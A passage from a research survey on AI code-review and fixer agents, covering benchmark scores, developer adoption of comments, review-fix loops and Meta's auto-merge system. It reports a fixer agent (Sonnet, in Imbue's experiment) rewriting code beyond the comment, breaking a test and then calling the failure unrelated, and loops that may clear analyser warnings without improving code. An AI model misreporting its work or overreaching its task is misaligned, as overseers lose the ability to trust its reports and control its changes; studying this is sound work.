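| Zhang and colleagues | Codex | 20.1% |
| Pereira and colleagues | GPT-5.2, criticising and revising its own review | 33.0% |
| Pereira and colleagues | Gemini Code Assist | 8.1% |

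Running several reviewers, or the same one several times, helps because each run finds different problems. Four tools together solved 41.5% of the tasks set by Zhang and colleagues, while the best single tool solved 32.1%. When Zeng and colleagues ran one model five times, only 27 of the roughly 950 requested changes appeared in all five runs. Merging five reviews by Gemini 2.5 Pro raised its F1 from 0.19 to 0.24, the best result in their study.

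Zhang and colleagues list human reviewers at 100% because the tests came from those reviewers' own comments, and only from comments that had led the researchers' coding agent to a successful fix. The score therefore does not measure how much human reviewers find. A second human reviewer might have raised different points and scored far below 100%.

The tests can also fail a tool that noticed the right problem. In PostHog, a program for analysing how people use software, a change limited certain names to 200 characters. The human reviewer asked for a field type with no length limit. Claude Code also warned that 200 might be too few, but suggested 400 or a note explaining the limit. It got no credit because the test checked for the unlimited field. Zhang and colleagues defend the result, arguing that a higher limit doesn't solve the underlying problem. Still, 82% of their tests inspect the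 source code instead of running it, so a good fix in another form could fail.

In the study by Zeng and colleagues, PR-Review found on average 55% of the requested changes to a program's logic, but only 19% of requests for a different approach to the solution and 13% of requests to reorganise code. The researchers suggest that many requests of the last two kinds are matters of taste, so another person might not have made them either. But these requests would also keep duplicated or badly organised code out of a codebase, so missing them matters for maintenance.

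Reviewer agents do better on serious bugs. In the November test by Pereira and colleagues, GPT-5.2 with self-criticism found 46% of the high-severity bugs and 27% of the medium-severity ones. Agents do worse when a pull request needs many changes. PR-Review with Gemini 2.5 Pro caught 38% of the requested changes in pull requests that needed only one, but 9% in those that needed five or more.

### How many comments are wrong

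In the March test by Pereira and colleagues, 3.6% of GPT-5.2's comments identified the known bug. This precision was bound to be low because the model made between seven and eight comments per pull request, and each pull request had only one known bug. Even if the model had found every bug, its precision would have been about 13%.

An AI judge rated 84% of the same comments useful because they either identified the bug or made another valid point. In a manual check by Zhang and colleagues, two people examined 92 comments from the four tools on six pull requests and judged 77 of them useful, which is also 84%. The tools mostly made reasonable points that the human reviewers had not made.

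These usefulness figures are unreliable too, because both AI models and human experts disagree when judging comments. In November, Pereira and colleagues had three AI models judge the same comments. GPT-5.4 rated 97.5% of the comments in GPT-5-mini's revised reviews useful, while DeepSeek V4 Flash rated only 41.7% useful. When three developers sorted 60 comments into bug reports, other valid suggestions and noise, pairs of them agreed on 48% to 75% of the comments.

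A later test contradicted a published finding that self-criticism lowers the share of useful comments in an agent's review. In March, asking GPT-5.2 to criticise its own review and look for missed bugs cut that share from 84% to 66%, and the researchers described a trade-off between finding bugs and avoiding noise. In November, self-criticism raised the share slightly, from 86% to 90%. It uncovered more bugs in both tests, although GPT-5.2's gain in November was small enough that it could be due to chance.

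Precision also depends on what share of pull requests have problems. In the study by Zeng and colleagues, PR-Review with Gemini 2.5 Pro had a precision of 17% across all 1,000 pull requests, but 30% to 44% on those that needed changes. A team whose pull requests are mostly clean will therefore see a higher share of false alarms than a careless team using the same tool.

Zeng and colleagues examined 100 of PR-Review's false alarms about program behaviour and sorted them by cause.

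- In 48%, the tool had ignored the surrounding code. In the astronomy library Astropy, for instance, it warned that a value might have the wrong type and cause an error, although the same change had just given it the right type.
- In 17%, it treated a large change as risky without identifying a fault.
- In 16%, the comment was too vague to act on.
- In 13%, it didn't know the conventions of the project or field.

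Letting a reviewer read the whole codebase ought to prevent many of these mistakes, as OpenAI found with GPT-5, but access alone isn't enough. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, an agent that could explore the codebase had a precision of 10%, lower than PR-Review's, which worked from the diff with more carefully written instructions.

### Results for newer models

*(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (October 2026) presents the most recent large test of reviewer agents. The test has 1,800 review tasks in five programming languages, taken from 98 public projects and two large industrial codebases. The answer key lists bugs that people confirmed and fixed.

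Claude Opus 5 did best, catching 79.6% of the bugs that people had found before the merge and 64.2% of those they had found only afterwards, counting only its top five comments. The second figure matters more for maintenance because those bugs had got past the original reviewers. Scores for the leading models rose steadily over six months of 2026.

These figures measure recall, so a reviewer that catches the one known bug in a pull request has full recall even if it also makes four useless comments. The reviewers still sometimes failed to account for how the rest of the codebase or an outside library behaves.

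The November test by Pereira and colleagues gives a much lower figure, 33%, mostly because the test was harder and the reviewers were weaker. GPT-5.2 is about a year old, and it saw only the diff and could not search the codebase or run anything. The two tests also used different bugs. Both use public code, so some models may have seen the bugs and their fixes in training, which would inflate the scores.

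A newer model may also make fewer comments without finding more problems. In the Alibaba study, Li and colleagues ran Claude Code's local review command with Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.8. The newer model raised precision from 7% to 16%, but recall fell from 29% to 13%. Codex made even fewer comments, with a precision of 28% and a recall of 5%. The researchers were comparing these tools with their own, which had the highest F1.

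### Why companies report higher scores

Companies that build reviewers publish much better numbers. The weighted precision of DoorDash's reviewer was between 84% and 92%, and Anthropic's engineers marked fewer than 1% of findings as incorrect.

Much of the gap probably comes from how companies count. A company can judge each comment on its merits, so a true report of an unlisted bug counts as correct. Counting this way raised GPT-5.2's result from 4% to 84% in the March test by Pereira and colleagues. Counting only explicit complaints as errors, as Anthropic did, gives a still higher figure.

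Companies also choose the code and bugs used to test their reviewers, and can adjust a reviewer until it does well on them. A reviewer tuned to one company's conventions may be more accurate on that company's code, but its score won't apply to other codebases.

A reviewer can miss most bugs even when most of its comments are useful. In November, Pereira and colleagues found that 78% of Gemini Code Assist's comments were useful, but that it missed 92% of the known bugs. They advise teams to test a reviewer on known defects before relying on it. A team can do this by running the reviewer on the pull requests that introduced bugs customers reported last year.

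### What developers do with the comments

For *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review*, Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026) collected 278,790 review conversations from 300 public projects between 2022 and November 2025. Each conversation began with a comment on particular lines of code. Many comments included a suggestion, which is replacement code that the code's author can accept directly.

The researchers counted a suggestion as adopted if a later commit changed the same line, made it more similar to the suggested code than to the original, and survived until the merge.

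| | AI reviewers | People |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestions | 88,011 | 25,673 |
| Share adopted | 16.6% | 56.5% |
| Adopted (approximate) | 14,600 | 14,500 |
| Not adopted (approximate) | 73,400 | 11,200 |

AI reviewers therefore produced as many adopted suggestions as people did, but more than six times as many that developers did not adopt. For suggestions about defects alone, the adoption rates were almost the same as overall, at 16.7% for AI and 53.7% for people.

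The comparison is uneven because people and AI reviewers were commenting on different code, and because an author may find it harder to ignore a colleague than a bot. The study also has very little data on AI reviewing AI-written code. Only 928 of the 155,397 conversations that an AI reviewer started were about agents' code, and in most of those the agent was reviewing its own work.

Zhong and colleagues examined 383 AI suggestions that developers had replied to but not adopted, to find out why. The suggestion was wrong in 28.7% of cases. In another 24.0%, the reviewer was right about the problem, but the developer fixed it in a different way. In other cases the change was unnecessary, the developer preferred another style, or the fix could wait. But at least 85% of the conversations that AI reviewers started ended with the first comment, and nobody knows why those developers didn't reply.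 They may have fixed the problem silently, disagreed, or never read the comment.

AI reviewers also make a narrower range of comments than people do, with more than 95% suggesting improvements or reporting defects. When people reviewed human-written code, 31% of their opening comments were questions about what the code was for or why the author had written it that way, compared with 17% when they reviewed agents' code. Such questions spread the understanding that a team needs to maintain its code.

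In *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality*, Chowdhury, Banik and colleagues (2026) studied reviews of agents' pull requests from AIDev. Maintainers merged 45% of the pull requests that only bots had commented on, compared with 68% of those that only people had commented on. The researchers blame the lower rate on noise in the bots' comments. In 60% of the 98 abandoned pull requests that only bots had reviewed, fewer than about a third of the comments dealt with anything important. For 12 of the 13 bots, the average share of comments that did so was below 60%.

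The evidence that noise is the cause is weak. The researchers measured it only in abandoned pull requests, so the comments on merged ones may have been just as noisy. Maintainers may also have left the pull requests they cared least about to the bots. The researchers identified important comments by searching for keywords about problems such as crashes and security holes, which would miss a plainly worded bug report. The bot with the most pull requests in the sample, GitHub Advanced Security, mainly posts warnings from security scanners, so the results don't describe AI reviewers alone.

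### What makes a comment lead to a change

In *Does AI Code Review Lead to Code Changes?*, Sun, Kuang and colleagues (2025) studied 16 AI review tools that projects can add to their automatic checks on GitHub. Most ran on OpenAI models from the GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 generations, so the study's rates are out of date, but the differences between tools are still informative.

The researchers had enough data to follow up comments from four of the tools. Developers acted on between 0.9% and 19.2% of each tool's comments, compared with 60% of human comments in the same projects over the same periods. The two tools with rates of 0.9% and 4.2% reviewed a whole file at a time and left the developer to work out which lines each comment was about. The other two, with rates of 6.5% and 19.2%, commented on particular blocks of changed lines.

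For the most widely used tool, 40% of comments made no suggestion or only a general one, such as advice to test thoroughly. Vagueness doesn't fully explain why developers acted on tools' comments less often than on people's. Among comments that made a specific suggestion, developers acted on about 25% of those from the best tool, compared with 75% of those from people.

Sun and colleagues then trained a statistical model to predict which suggestions developers would act on. Developers were more likely to act on short comments and on comments that included code. Comments also led to more changes when a developer had asked for the review than when it ran automatically.

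These are correlations. A developer who asks for a review probably already wants to change something, so requiring manual requests might not raise the rate. Short comments that give exact locations are easier to recommend, because they at least take less time to read. In the study by Zhong and colleagues, AI reviewers could have been much briefer, since they wrote about 30 tokens for every line of human-written code under review, compared with about four for human reviewers.

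### Why adoption is a poor measure of quality

Companies like adoption rates because they come from real work and don't require a set of known correct answers. Zhang and colleagues report that the evaluation of Atlassian's reviewer, RovoDev, relied on such measures. Outsiders can rarely check the results because they would need access to the company's systems.

But a high rate doesn't prove that the comments were right or worth making. Suppose a reviewer agent makes four comments on a change to the invoicing program, and a researcher counts a comment as adopted if the developer then changes the line it refers to.

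| Comment | Is it right? | What the developer does | Counted as adopted? |
|---|---|---|---|
| `amount` is a vague name | A matter of taste | Renames it | Yes |
| The page may crash for customers without a discount | No | Adds a needless check | Yes |
| This line makes reminder emails show −100 euros | Yes | Corrects the calculation in `reminders.py` instead | No |
| Invoices in Danish kroner show the wrong amount | Yes | Means to fix it later and forgets | No |

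The adoption rate is 50%, but the two comments the developer adopted hardly mattered. The two that did matter were either ignored by the developer or missed by the measure. A reviewer that made only comments like the first one could score 100% without finding a bug.

Differences in counting also make published rates hard to compare. OpenAI's 52.7% and DoorDash's 60.2% are more than three times the 16.6% that Zhong and colleagues found. But the two companies measured their own AI reviewers among their own engineers, and DoorDash counted only serious findings. Zhong and colleagues studied 16 AI reviewers across 300 projects and counted a suggestion as a success only if the new code resembled it, so a correct warning that led to a different fix counted as a failure.

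Adopted suggestions can add to the maintenance burden. Zhong and colleagues measured the code before and after 3,382 adopted suggestions. Those from AI reviewers added about one branch (a point where the program chooses between paths) for every ten suggestions, while those from people added almost none. The AI suggestions also added twice as many statements as the human ones. Some of the extra branches will be checks that the code needed, but others may be as unnecessary as the one in the table.

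## What happens when criticism is sent back to a coding agent?

A coding agent that acts on criticism repairs some faulty code and breaks some correct code. Sending criticism back helps when first attempts are often wrong and the agent making the repairs is strong, but it can do net harm when most attempts are already correct. In a large comparison from October 2026, sending a reviewer's comments back raised the average success rate of thirteen models by less than one percentage point. Running the same agent four times and keeping the best result did about as well.

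### Three steps that can fail

Suppose a reviewer agent reports that the invoicing program's reminder emails show −100 euros. The report goes to a fixer agent, which edits code in response to review comments or failed tests, and three things must then go right.

1. The criticism must be correct. If the reviewer had warned of a crash that can't happen, any change would be needless at best.
2. The fixer must understand the problem. The discount function now returns 2 instead of 0.02, so the code for reminders has to divide by 100. A fixer that simply replaced negative amounts with zero would get rid of the −100, but the email would tell the customer that nothing is due.
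3. The repair must break nothing else. If the fixer makes the function return 0.02 again, the reminders will be right, but the invoice page will still divide by 100 and charge 99.98 euros instead of 98.

*FC-SWE* (2026), a paper on training coding agents, has a real example of the third problem. A file-processing routine in the web framework Django crashed when its maximum number of passes was zero, because it set a flag only during a pass. One agent moved the line that sets the flag to before the first pass. This stopped the crash, but the routine no longer reset the flag on later passes, and 30 regression tests failed. A better repair set the flag before the first pass and kept the reset.

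Agents differ a lot in how well they repair code. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), Qwen Code improved the program in 31.6% of 396 repairs, changed nothing that mattered in 58.1%, and introduced regressions in 10.4%. Claude Code and Codex did best.

### When most of the code is already correct

Suppose a reviewer and fixer together repair half of the faulty changes they receive and break a tenth of the correct ones. If 60 of 100 changes start out correct, the pair repairs 20 and breaks 6, leaving 74 correct. If 90 start out correct, the pair repairs 5 and breaks 9, leaving 86.

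In general, the loop helps only if

share faulty × repair rate > share correct × breakage rate

When 90% of changes are correct, the repair rate must be more than nine times the breakage rate.

Xiang, Zhang and colleagues measured both rates in *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (2026). They had Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 each solve 116 programming-contest problems, then had each model review both sets of solutions. The reviewer could not run the code, and it returned a final program instead of comments, so it also did the fixing.

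| Author | Reviewer | Wrong solutions repaired | Correct solutions broken | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.7 | 26 of 33 | 5 of 83 | +21 |
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | 21 of 33 | 6 of 83 | +15 |
| Opus 4.7 | Opus 4.7 | 3 of 10 | 3 of 106 | 0 |
| Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | 13 of 106 | −10 |

Opus broke fewer than 3% of its own correct solutions but gained nothing, because only ten of its solutions were wrong to start with. The gains and the loss in the other three rows are statistically significant.

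In the cases the researchers read, helpful reviews tended to fix one detail, while harmful ones discarded a working design. GPT-5.5, for example, replaced a correct method of finding a moving median with one that failed the tests. The instructions may have encouraged such rewrites, because the reviewer had to produce a program every time and was not asked to decide first whether the code needed changing. A reviewer that could run tests would have caught some of its own mistakes. The effect of review also depends on how hard the task is, so Opus might benefit from it on tasks where it fails more often.

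### Imbue's experiment

Imbue's *How AI code review can make correct code worse* (2026) describes an experiment from April with three agents. An implementer attempted a task, a reviewer commented on the code, and a fixer edited it in response. None of them saw the others' conversations, and the fixer could not see the tests used for scoring.

Imbue, an AI company, studied reviewers and fixers on subsets drawn from 175 Python tasks in SWE-bench Pro. The reviewer was either Anthropic's Code Review service or Vet, an open-source agent. The fixer was either Claude Opus or the weaker Claude Sonnet.

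Review and fixing made no statistically significant difference to the mean score. The score did not change in more than 70% of trials, although some of those trials improved the code in ways the tests did not measure. For example, the reviewer noticed that the web browser qutebrowser never recorded finishing a set-up step, so it repeated the step every time it looked up its version, and the fixer corrected this. The score rose on some other tasks. An implementer's change to the automation tool Ansible passed 22 of 23 tests, and every fixer that received the review got it to pass all 23.

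Valid comments could also lead an agent to break correct code. On another qutebrowser task, Opus had correctly fixed the way the program reads colours, and the reviewer asked only for more tests. Sonnet added the tests but also rewrote the rounding, which broke an existing test. It then ran the tests and reported that the failure was unrelated to its changes. Imbue calls changes that go beyond the comment "overreach".

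Imbue tested how often review damages correct code, using 15 tasks that the implementer had already solved. The reviewer commented on eight, mostly to ask for tests, and a fixer then broke one of the solutions. With so few tasks, the true rate of damage could be anywhere from under 1% to about 32%.

Longer comments made Sonnet's overreach worse. In 64 trials on 16 tasks, Imbue compared short summaries with full comments, which included the reviewer's detailed reasoning.

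| Fixer | Comments | Average lines changed | Most lines changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus | Full | 11 | 58 |
| Opus | Summary | 9 | 52 |
| Sonnet | Full | 46 | 343 |
| Sonnet | Summary | 19 | 160 |

On one Ansible task, the reviewer reported a memory leak, a typing error and some unused code. When Sonnet received summaries of these comments, it dealt with all three problems by changing four lines, and the code still passed 16 of 17 tests. With the full comments, it changed 113 lines across eight files, and the code passed only 8 tests. The detailed evidence that helps a person check a comment may therefore mislead a weak coding agent, so a team could keep that evidence for people and send the agent a summary.

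Imbue originally instructed the fixer to "fix the issues identified in the review comments." It then tried softer instructions, such as to address an issue only "when you are confident the fix is correct". All of them reduced Sonnet's overreach and eliminated its worst regressions, but they had little effect on Opus. A fixer that may skip comments will presumably leave more real problems for people to fix, and Imbue does not report how many comments were skipped.

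### AI-generated fixes at Meta

A fix can also take up reviewers' time, as Meta found when it tested a tool that writes fixes for human reviewers' comments. *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (Maddila, Ghorbani and colleagues, 2025) describes the tool. One AI model first decides whether a comment calls for a code change, and another writes a patch. The tool shows the patch if it passes the automatic checks or a reviewer approves it, and the person who wrote the code decides whether to apply it.

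In late 2024, Meta ran two randomised trials of patches written by GPT-4o. In the first, both authors and reviewers saw the patches. Changes spent 5.5% longer in review than in the control group, and reviewers spent 6.7% more time looking at them. Reviewers felt they had to check the AI's patch as well as the author's code.

In the second trial, the tool collapsed the patches on reviewers' screens, though reviewers could still open them. The increases shrank to 0.4% and 1.2%, too small to distinguish from zero. Authors applied patches for 10.5% of the comments that called for a change, about the same as the 10.7% in the first trial.

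Hiding the patches from reviewers made sense because the author still had to approve each one. If an agent applies its own fixes, the reviewer may be the only person who sees them, and hiding them would remove that check. The trials measured time and acceptance, so they don't show how many patches introduced new faults.

Meta later trained its own models on past review comments and fixes. Authors applied the best model's patches for 19.75% of the comments that called for a change.

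### Does revision beat trying again?

Methods such as Self-Refine (2023) raised early hopes for self-repair by having one model write an answer, criticise it and revise it. A 2024 study by Olausson and colleagues, summarised by Xiang and colleagues, found only modest gains when models repaired their own code, because they gave poor feedback on it. The largest gains came when a stronger model repaired a weaker one's code.

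Later work suggests that models do better when external feedback, such as a failed test, shows what is wrong. In *Unlocking LLM Code Correction with Iterative Feedback Loops* (2026), four models solved more of 32 difficult problems after receiving error messages and details of failed tests.

But an agent that gets several tries will succeed more often even without feedback, so *Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026) compared several methods at the same budget. One comparison used DeepSWE, a set of 113 tasks in real codebases, and gave each method a budget of four complete runs of the agent. The "best of four" method kept the attempt that did best on the visible tests and a static analyser, without any criticism or revision.

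| Model | One attempt | Self-criticism | Separate reviewer | Best of four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 75.2% | 68.5% | 76.6% | 71.9% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 76.6% | 77.2% | 80.3% | 79.9% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 71.6% | 70.4% | 75.5% | 74.3% |
| Average of all 13 models | 55.6% | 54.3% | 56.3% | 56.4% |

Opus 5.5's drop after self-criticism is barely statistically significant, and with only 113 tasks, gains of three or four points could easily be due to chance. A separate reviewer looks safer than self-criticism, but the table gives little reason to prefer it to extra attempts.

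The results for maintainability were similar. On smaller tasks, self-criticism reduced the problems that a static analyser found, but best of four reduced them further on all four models tested. A loop that sent the analyser's findings back to the model cut the number of maintainability problems per line by more than 60%. But an AI judge rated the resulting code lower than the best-of-four code for every model, so some of the changes may have removed the analyser's warnings without making the code easier to maintain.

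### Quality and security over many rounds

Code can get worse when an agent keeps revising it without tests or a person to check each round. Shukla, Joshi and Syed (2025), in *Security Degradation in Iterative AI Code Generation*, gave GPT-4o ten secure pieces of C and Java code and asked it to improve each one ten times in a row. The requests were for speed, new features, better security, or just better code. The code averaged 2.1 vulnerabilities per piece in the first rounds and 6.2 in the last three.

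Requests for features led to 158 vulnerabilities, and requests for security to 38. Some of the increase is expected because each new feature is another place for a flaw, but the security requests should have added none. In one common failure, the model replaced a standard encryption function with its own version. *SCAFFOLD-CEGIS* (2026) found that the same model's revisions made security worse in 28.6% of cases even when the instructions asked for stronger security.

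Correctness can decline too. In *CodeChat-Eval* (2026), models revised short programs in response to a series of follow-up instructions. By the end, the share of correct programs had fallen by 19.2% for GPT-5 Nano, the least affected model, and by 69.2% for Llama 3.1 8B.

GPT-4o is now old and the other two models are small, so stronger agents probably do less damage. A request to make code "better" also leaves an agent much freer to make needless changes than a comment about one wrong amount does.

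### Does a different model make a better reviewer?

OpenAI's results suggested that a reviewer may miss the same problems as an author built on the same model. But different models also make similar mistakes. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) cites Kim and colleagues' study of more than 350 models. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time.

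Song compared review by the model that wrote the work with review by models from other companies. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 short programs, tutorials and presentation scripts, and in separate sessions planted five errors in each. Opus and the other models then looked for the errors. GPT-5.4 had an F1 score of 0.32 and Opus had 0.29 in a fresh session, a difference that could be due to chance. Opus did slightly better than GPT-5.4 on the programs alone.

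One review by Opus and one by GPT-5.4 together found 56.7% of the errors, while two reviews by Opus found 42.7%. But two reviews by GPT-5.4 found almost as many as the mixed pair, so the improvement may have come from adding a more capable reviewer rather than a different one. Song also could not verify the records of Opus's reviews against the model's original output. Opus had planted the errors on purpose, so they are a weak test of whether it overlooks mistakes it makes by accident.

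The experiment by Xiang and colleagues did use accidental mistakes. GPT-5.5 repaired 21 of its own 33 wrong solutions, and Opus 4.7 repaired 26 of the same 33. Each model repaired only three of Opus's ten wrong solutions. So a model can find many of its own mistakes, and a reviewer's ability seems to matter at least as much as whether it wrote the code. *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (2026) also found no significant difference in final accuracy between self-review and review by a different kind of model, though it used only 100 maths problems.

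### How to limit the damage

The evidence supports giving the fixer narrow instructions. For the reminder emails, a team could tell it to correct the amount, leave all other behaviour unchanged, and report back if the repair seems to need a wider change.

After each repair, the system should rerun all the earlier tests and reject the repair if any of them now fail. The fixer should not make this decision, since Sonnet dismissed a failure it had caused in qutebrowser. If the fixer flags an old test as wrong, a person can decide. Kadam identifies tests as the main protection for correctness in loops that use feedback from tools, and found that most of the loops without tests either lost correctness or never measured it. Static analysis is a poor substitute. In one study that Kadam cites, adding it as a check raised the share of revisions with hidden security damage from 12.5% to 20.8%, because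 its rules did not detect when the model removed protective code.

The system also has to check that the original problem is gone. Some tools treat a comment as resolved once the line it refers to has changed. In the simulated code histories of *AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution* (2026), this rule wrongly marked 460 of 631 unresolved problems as resolved. The simulation included many deliberately misleading edits, so the rate in real projects may be quite different. Rerunning a test for the reported fault avoids this mistake.

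It makes sense to limit the number of rounds because later ones tend to help less and add more noise. *Another Turn, Better Output?* (2025) found that if a model had not produced correct code within three or four rounds, further vague requests rarely helped, and some programs grew to more than 30 times their original length. In *More Rounds, More Noise* (2026), an earlier report by Song, asking a reviewer to look for new errors in a second round produced 15% more real errors and about 60% more false alarms. Song's later paper does not rely on that report's conclusions.

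Stopping at the first review without complaints is also risky. In *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026), a single reading by an AI auditor flagged 10.7% of 110 defective pieces of code. A loop with that stopping rule would have accepted the other 89% after one review. Eight independent readings together flagged 30.0%, and the eighth still found new defects. Each reading started afresh, so the auditor was not being prompted to add to an earlier list.

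Finally, the loop needs a way to reject a comment. *Adversarial Review* (Qiu and Gill, 2026) added a critic agent that challenges the reviewer's comments before the coding agent edits anything. Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 77% of 105 contest problems alone, 77% with one reviewer, and 87% with a reviewer and a critic. On 500 real software issues, the success rate rose from 71.6% to 75.2%, but the system used about 4.5 times as many tokens. Some of that gain may come from the extra tokens, although a more elaborate five-agent system reached only 72.6%.

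The critic sometimes dropped a real bug because the reviewer replied confidently. In a separate test of review quality, Qiu and Gill therefore required the critic to state whether its objection rested on specific code, and the reviewer to cite code to keep a disputed comment. F1 rose from 0.46 to 0.53.

A critic also needs to reject comments that are reasonable but outside the task. One task in the astronomy library Astropy was to add a single option for writing tables. The reviewer asked what would happen if a user read a table instead, and the critic did not reject the question. The coding agent then added a new reading function and removed an existing setting, and the result failed the hidden tests. Working alone, the same model had made a smaller change that passed.

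## Do testers and reviewer agents reduce escaped defects, and what is left for people?

Built-in testers and reviewer agents stop some bugs before the merge, but no good comparison yet shows how many fewer defects reach users because of them. The published trials of AI review tools measured how long review took. Meta reports far fewer production failures among changes that its AI system approved, but it had picked its safest changes for that system. People still have to decide what the software should do, judge designs and risky changes, and know the code well enough to step in when an agent fails.

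### Comments, speed and satisfaction

Suppose the invoicing firm installs a reviewer agent. Six months later, pull requests get twice as many comments and merge in half the time, and the programmers like the tool. But customers may still report as many wrong invoices as before. The extra comments may be about variable names, and the merges may be faster because the senior programmers now skim code the agent has approved.

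*DeputyDev* (Khare, Saini and colleagues, 2025) describes a controlled trial of an AI reviewer with more than 200 engineers at the health-care company TATA 1mg. For 30 days in July and August 2024, the AI reviewed a third of the pull requests, and the rest formed two control groups. The table covers the 721 pull requests that remained after the researchers removed the largest 25%, the smallest 10%, and projects with unbalanced groups.

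| Group | Pull requests | Median review time | Average review time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI reviewer | 239 | 25 minutes | 198 hours |
| First control group | 244 | 46 minutes | 240 hours |
| Second control group | 238 | 47 minutes | 278 hours |

The typical review probably got faster, since the median time fell by almost half and the two control groups have similar medians. The averages are weaker evidence because the control groups, which were treated the same, differ by 39 hours, nearly as much as the 42 hours between the AI group and the first control group.

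Khare and colleagues do not explain how they assigned pull requests to the groups. The version of the tool they tested, which ran on GPT-4o, was also simpler than the one they recommend. Most importantly, they did not count defects, and a reviewer who read half as much of the code might also finish in half the time.

Meta's randomised trials of AI-written patches have the same gap. Maddila and colleagues call them safety trials, but they use "safe" to mean that the tool does not lengthen review.

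An AI reviewer may also increase maintainers' work. *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (Xu, Medappa and Tunc, 2026) compared 689 maintainers of public Python projects who began using GitHub's Copilot reviewer with 1,902 who did not. After adopting it, maintainers reviewed about 10% more pull requests, with about 14% more comments on each. Contributions from people jumped in the first month and later fell below the control group's level, while those from bots kept growing. Most of these bots were older programs that follow fixed rules, not coding agents.

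Maintainers may have turned to the AI reviewer because they expected a busy period, so the reviewer may not have caused all of the extra work. Xu and colleagues also found that people's pull requests merged slightly faster with AI review, while bots' merged more slowly. The slower merging may have nothing to do with the reviewer, because the researchers compared bots' AI-reviewed pull requests with everyone's unreviewed ones, and bots' work may merge more slowly anyway.

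### A million pull requests

*From Human-Centric to Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) covers 1.02 million pull requests from 207 public projects between May 2022 and February 2026. It divides each project's history into three periods, whose dates differ between projects. The first period ended when the project first used a reviewer based on a language model, and the second ended when it first used a reviewer agent, which could search the codebase and run tools.

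The researchers measured speed as the number of days from opening a pull request to the final decision, divided by its size in thousands of lines. For quality, they counted six "review smells", which are warning signs in the review process:

- The decision took more than two days.
- The change was longer than 500 lines.
- Reviewers asked for changes more than three times.
- The description was empty or lacked context.
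- Nobody but the author reviewed the change.
- The same reviewer handled at least half of the author's pull requests.

The table compares the first period with the third.

| How projects adopted AI reviewers | Share of projects | Days per 1,000 lines at first | Change in days | Change in share of pull requests with a smell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradually | 46% | 8.5 | −2.5 | +2.0 points (not significant) |
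| Rapidly, before agents arrived | 22% | 5.4 | −0.1 (not significant) | +4.4 points |
| Rapidly, once agents arrived | 32% | 10.4 | −4.5 | +2.5 points (not significant) |

Decisions got faster in two of the three groups, and quality did not clearly improve in any. Both measures have problems. Speed is measured in days per 1,000 lines, so a two-day review counts as 10 for a 200-line change but 5 for a 400-line change. Reviews therefore look faster when changes get bigger, and agents tended to review bigger changes in the two groups that sped up. Some of the gain is probably real, because reviews that an agent started were also less likely to take more than two days, whatever the size of the change.

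The increase in smells came mainly from the rule about repeated reviewers, which 16% of reviews by people alone broke, compared with 53% of those involving agents. The rule makes sense for people, who have blind spots and may go easy on a friend. But a reviewer agent that comments on every pull request will always break it, so a violation mostly means that the tool is switched on.

Zhong and colleagues also give an example of how a decision can be fast without being careful. In most of the fastest reviews, an agent summarised the change and a person replied with one short comment. After an agent summarised one bug fix, the person wrote, "I cannot reproduce the bug, but the change looks very reasonable to me," and the project then merged the fix.

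### Reverts, incidents and later fixes

OpenAI's statement that fewer merged changes now need a later fix concerns the right outcome, but the company has published no figures.

At the company that set out to double its output, AI took over much of the reviewing, yet developers did not make unusually many bug fixes after merging AI-written code. This is mildly reassuring, but He et al. could not tell whether a fix touched the same files, and they counted only fixes by the original author. They also compared AI-written code with other code, rather than changes that had an AI reviewer with changes that had none.

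The biggest differences in outcomes come from Meta. Adams, Banga and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta*, describe a system called RADAR that can approve a change and merge it without a human reviewer. Most changes have to pass four checks:

1. Fixed rules exclude some authors, sources and types of code, including code covered by financial-reporting law.
2. A statistical model estimates the risk that the change will cause a failure in production. By default, human-written changes continue only if they are among the safest 5%. For AI-written changes from trusted sources, the limit is the safest 50%.
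3. An AI reviewer reads the change. It must find no sign of risk, such as a logic error, and be at least 8 out of 10 confident that the change is safe.
4. Automated tests and other routine checks must pass.

RADAR has reviewed 535,290 changes and merged 331,720. Developers reverted the changes it reviewed one-third as often as other changes, and the reviewed changes caused production incidents one-fiftieth as often.

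Selection could account for much of this difference. In an example from Adams and colleagues, the model flags the riskiest 10% of changes, which include 60% of those that cause incidents. A flagged change would be more than 13 times as likely to cause an incident as an unflagged one, before anyone reviewed either. RADAR's changes would probably have caused few incidents with human reviewers too.

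The results support the narrower conclusion that Meta could stop having people review its safest changes without an obvious rise in failures. Experts examined every incident and apparently concluded that a human reviewer would not have caught any of them. Adams and colleagues also saw no deterioration when Meta relaxed a risk limit from the safest 25% of changes to the safest 50%, though they don't report failure rates before and after separately.

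Some of the most direct evidence on testers also comes from Meta, where a test generator found eight real bugs in proposed changes, four of them serious. Some of those bugs would probably have reached users without it, but there was no comparison group, so nobody knows how many a reviewer or a later test would have caught.

None of these outcome comparisons is randomised. No published trial seems to have randomly assigned reviewer agents to pull requests and then counted escaped defects.

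Such a trial would be practical for a large company. Suppose 3% of merged pull requests need a fix within a month, roughly the rate in the AIDev data, and a reviewer agent reduces this to 2%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, the company would need about 3,800 merged pull requests with the agent and 3,800 without. That is far more than the 240 or so in each group of the DeputyDev trial, but several hundred developers with coding agents can merge 7,600 pull requests in a few weeks. A trial that counted only serious incidents would need many more pull requests, because such incidents are rarer.

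### Whether people still look closely

The benefit of a reviewer agent also depends on whether people keep reading the code. Suppose programmers introduce 20 defects into the invoicing program in a year, and human review catches half. If the firm adds an agent that also catches half, the agent finds 10 and the reviewers catch 5 of the rest, so 5 escape. But if the reviewers trust the agent and stop reading, 10 escape, as many as before.

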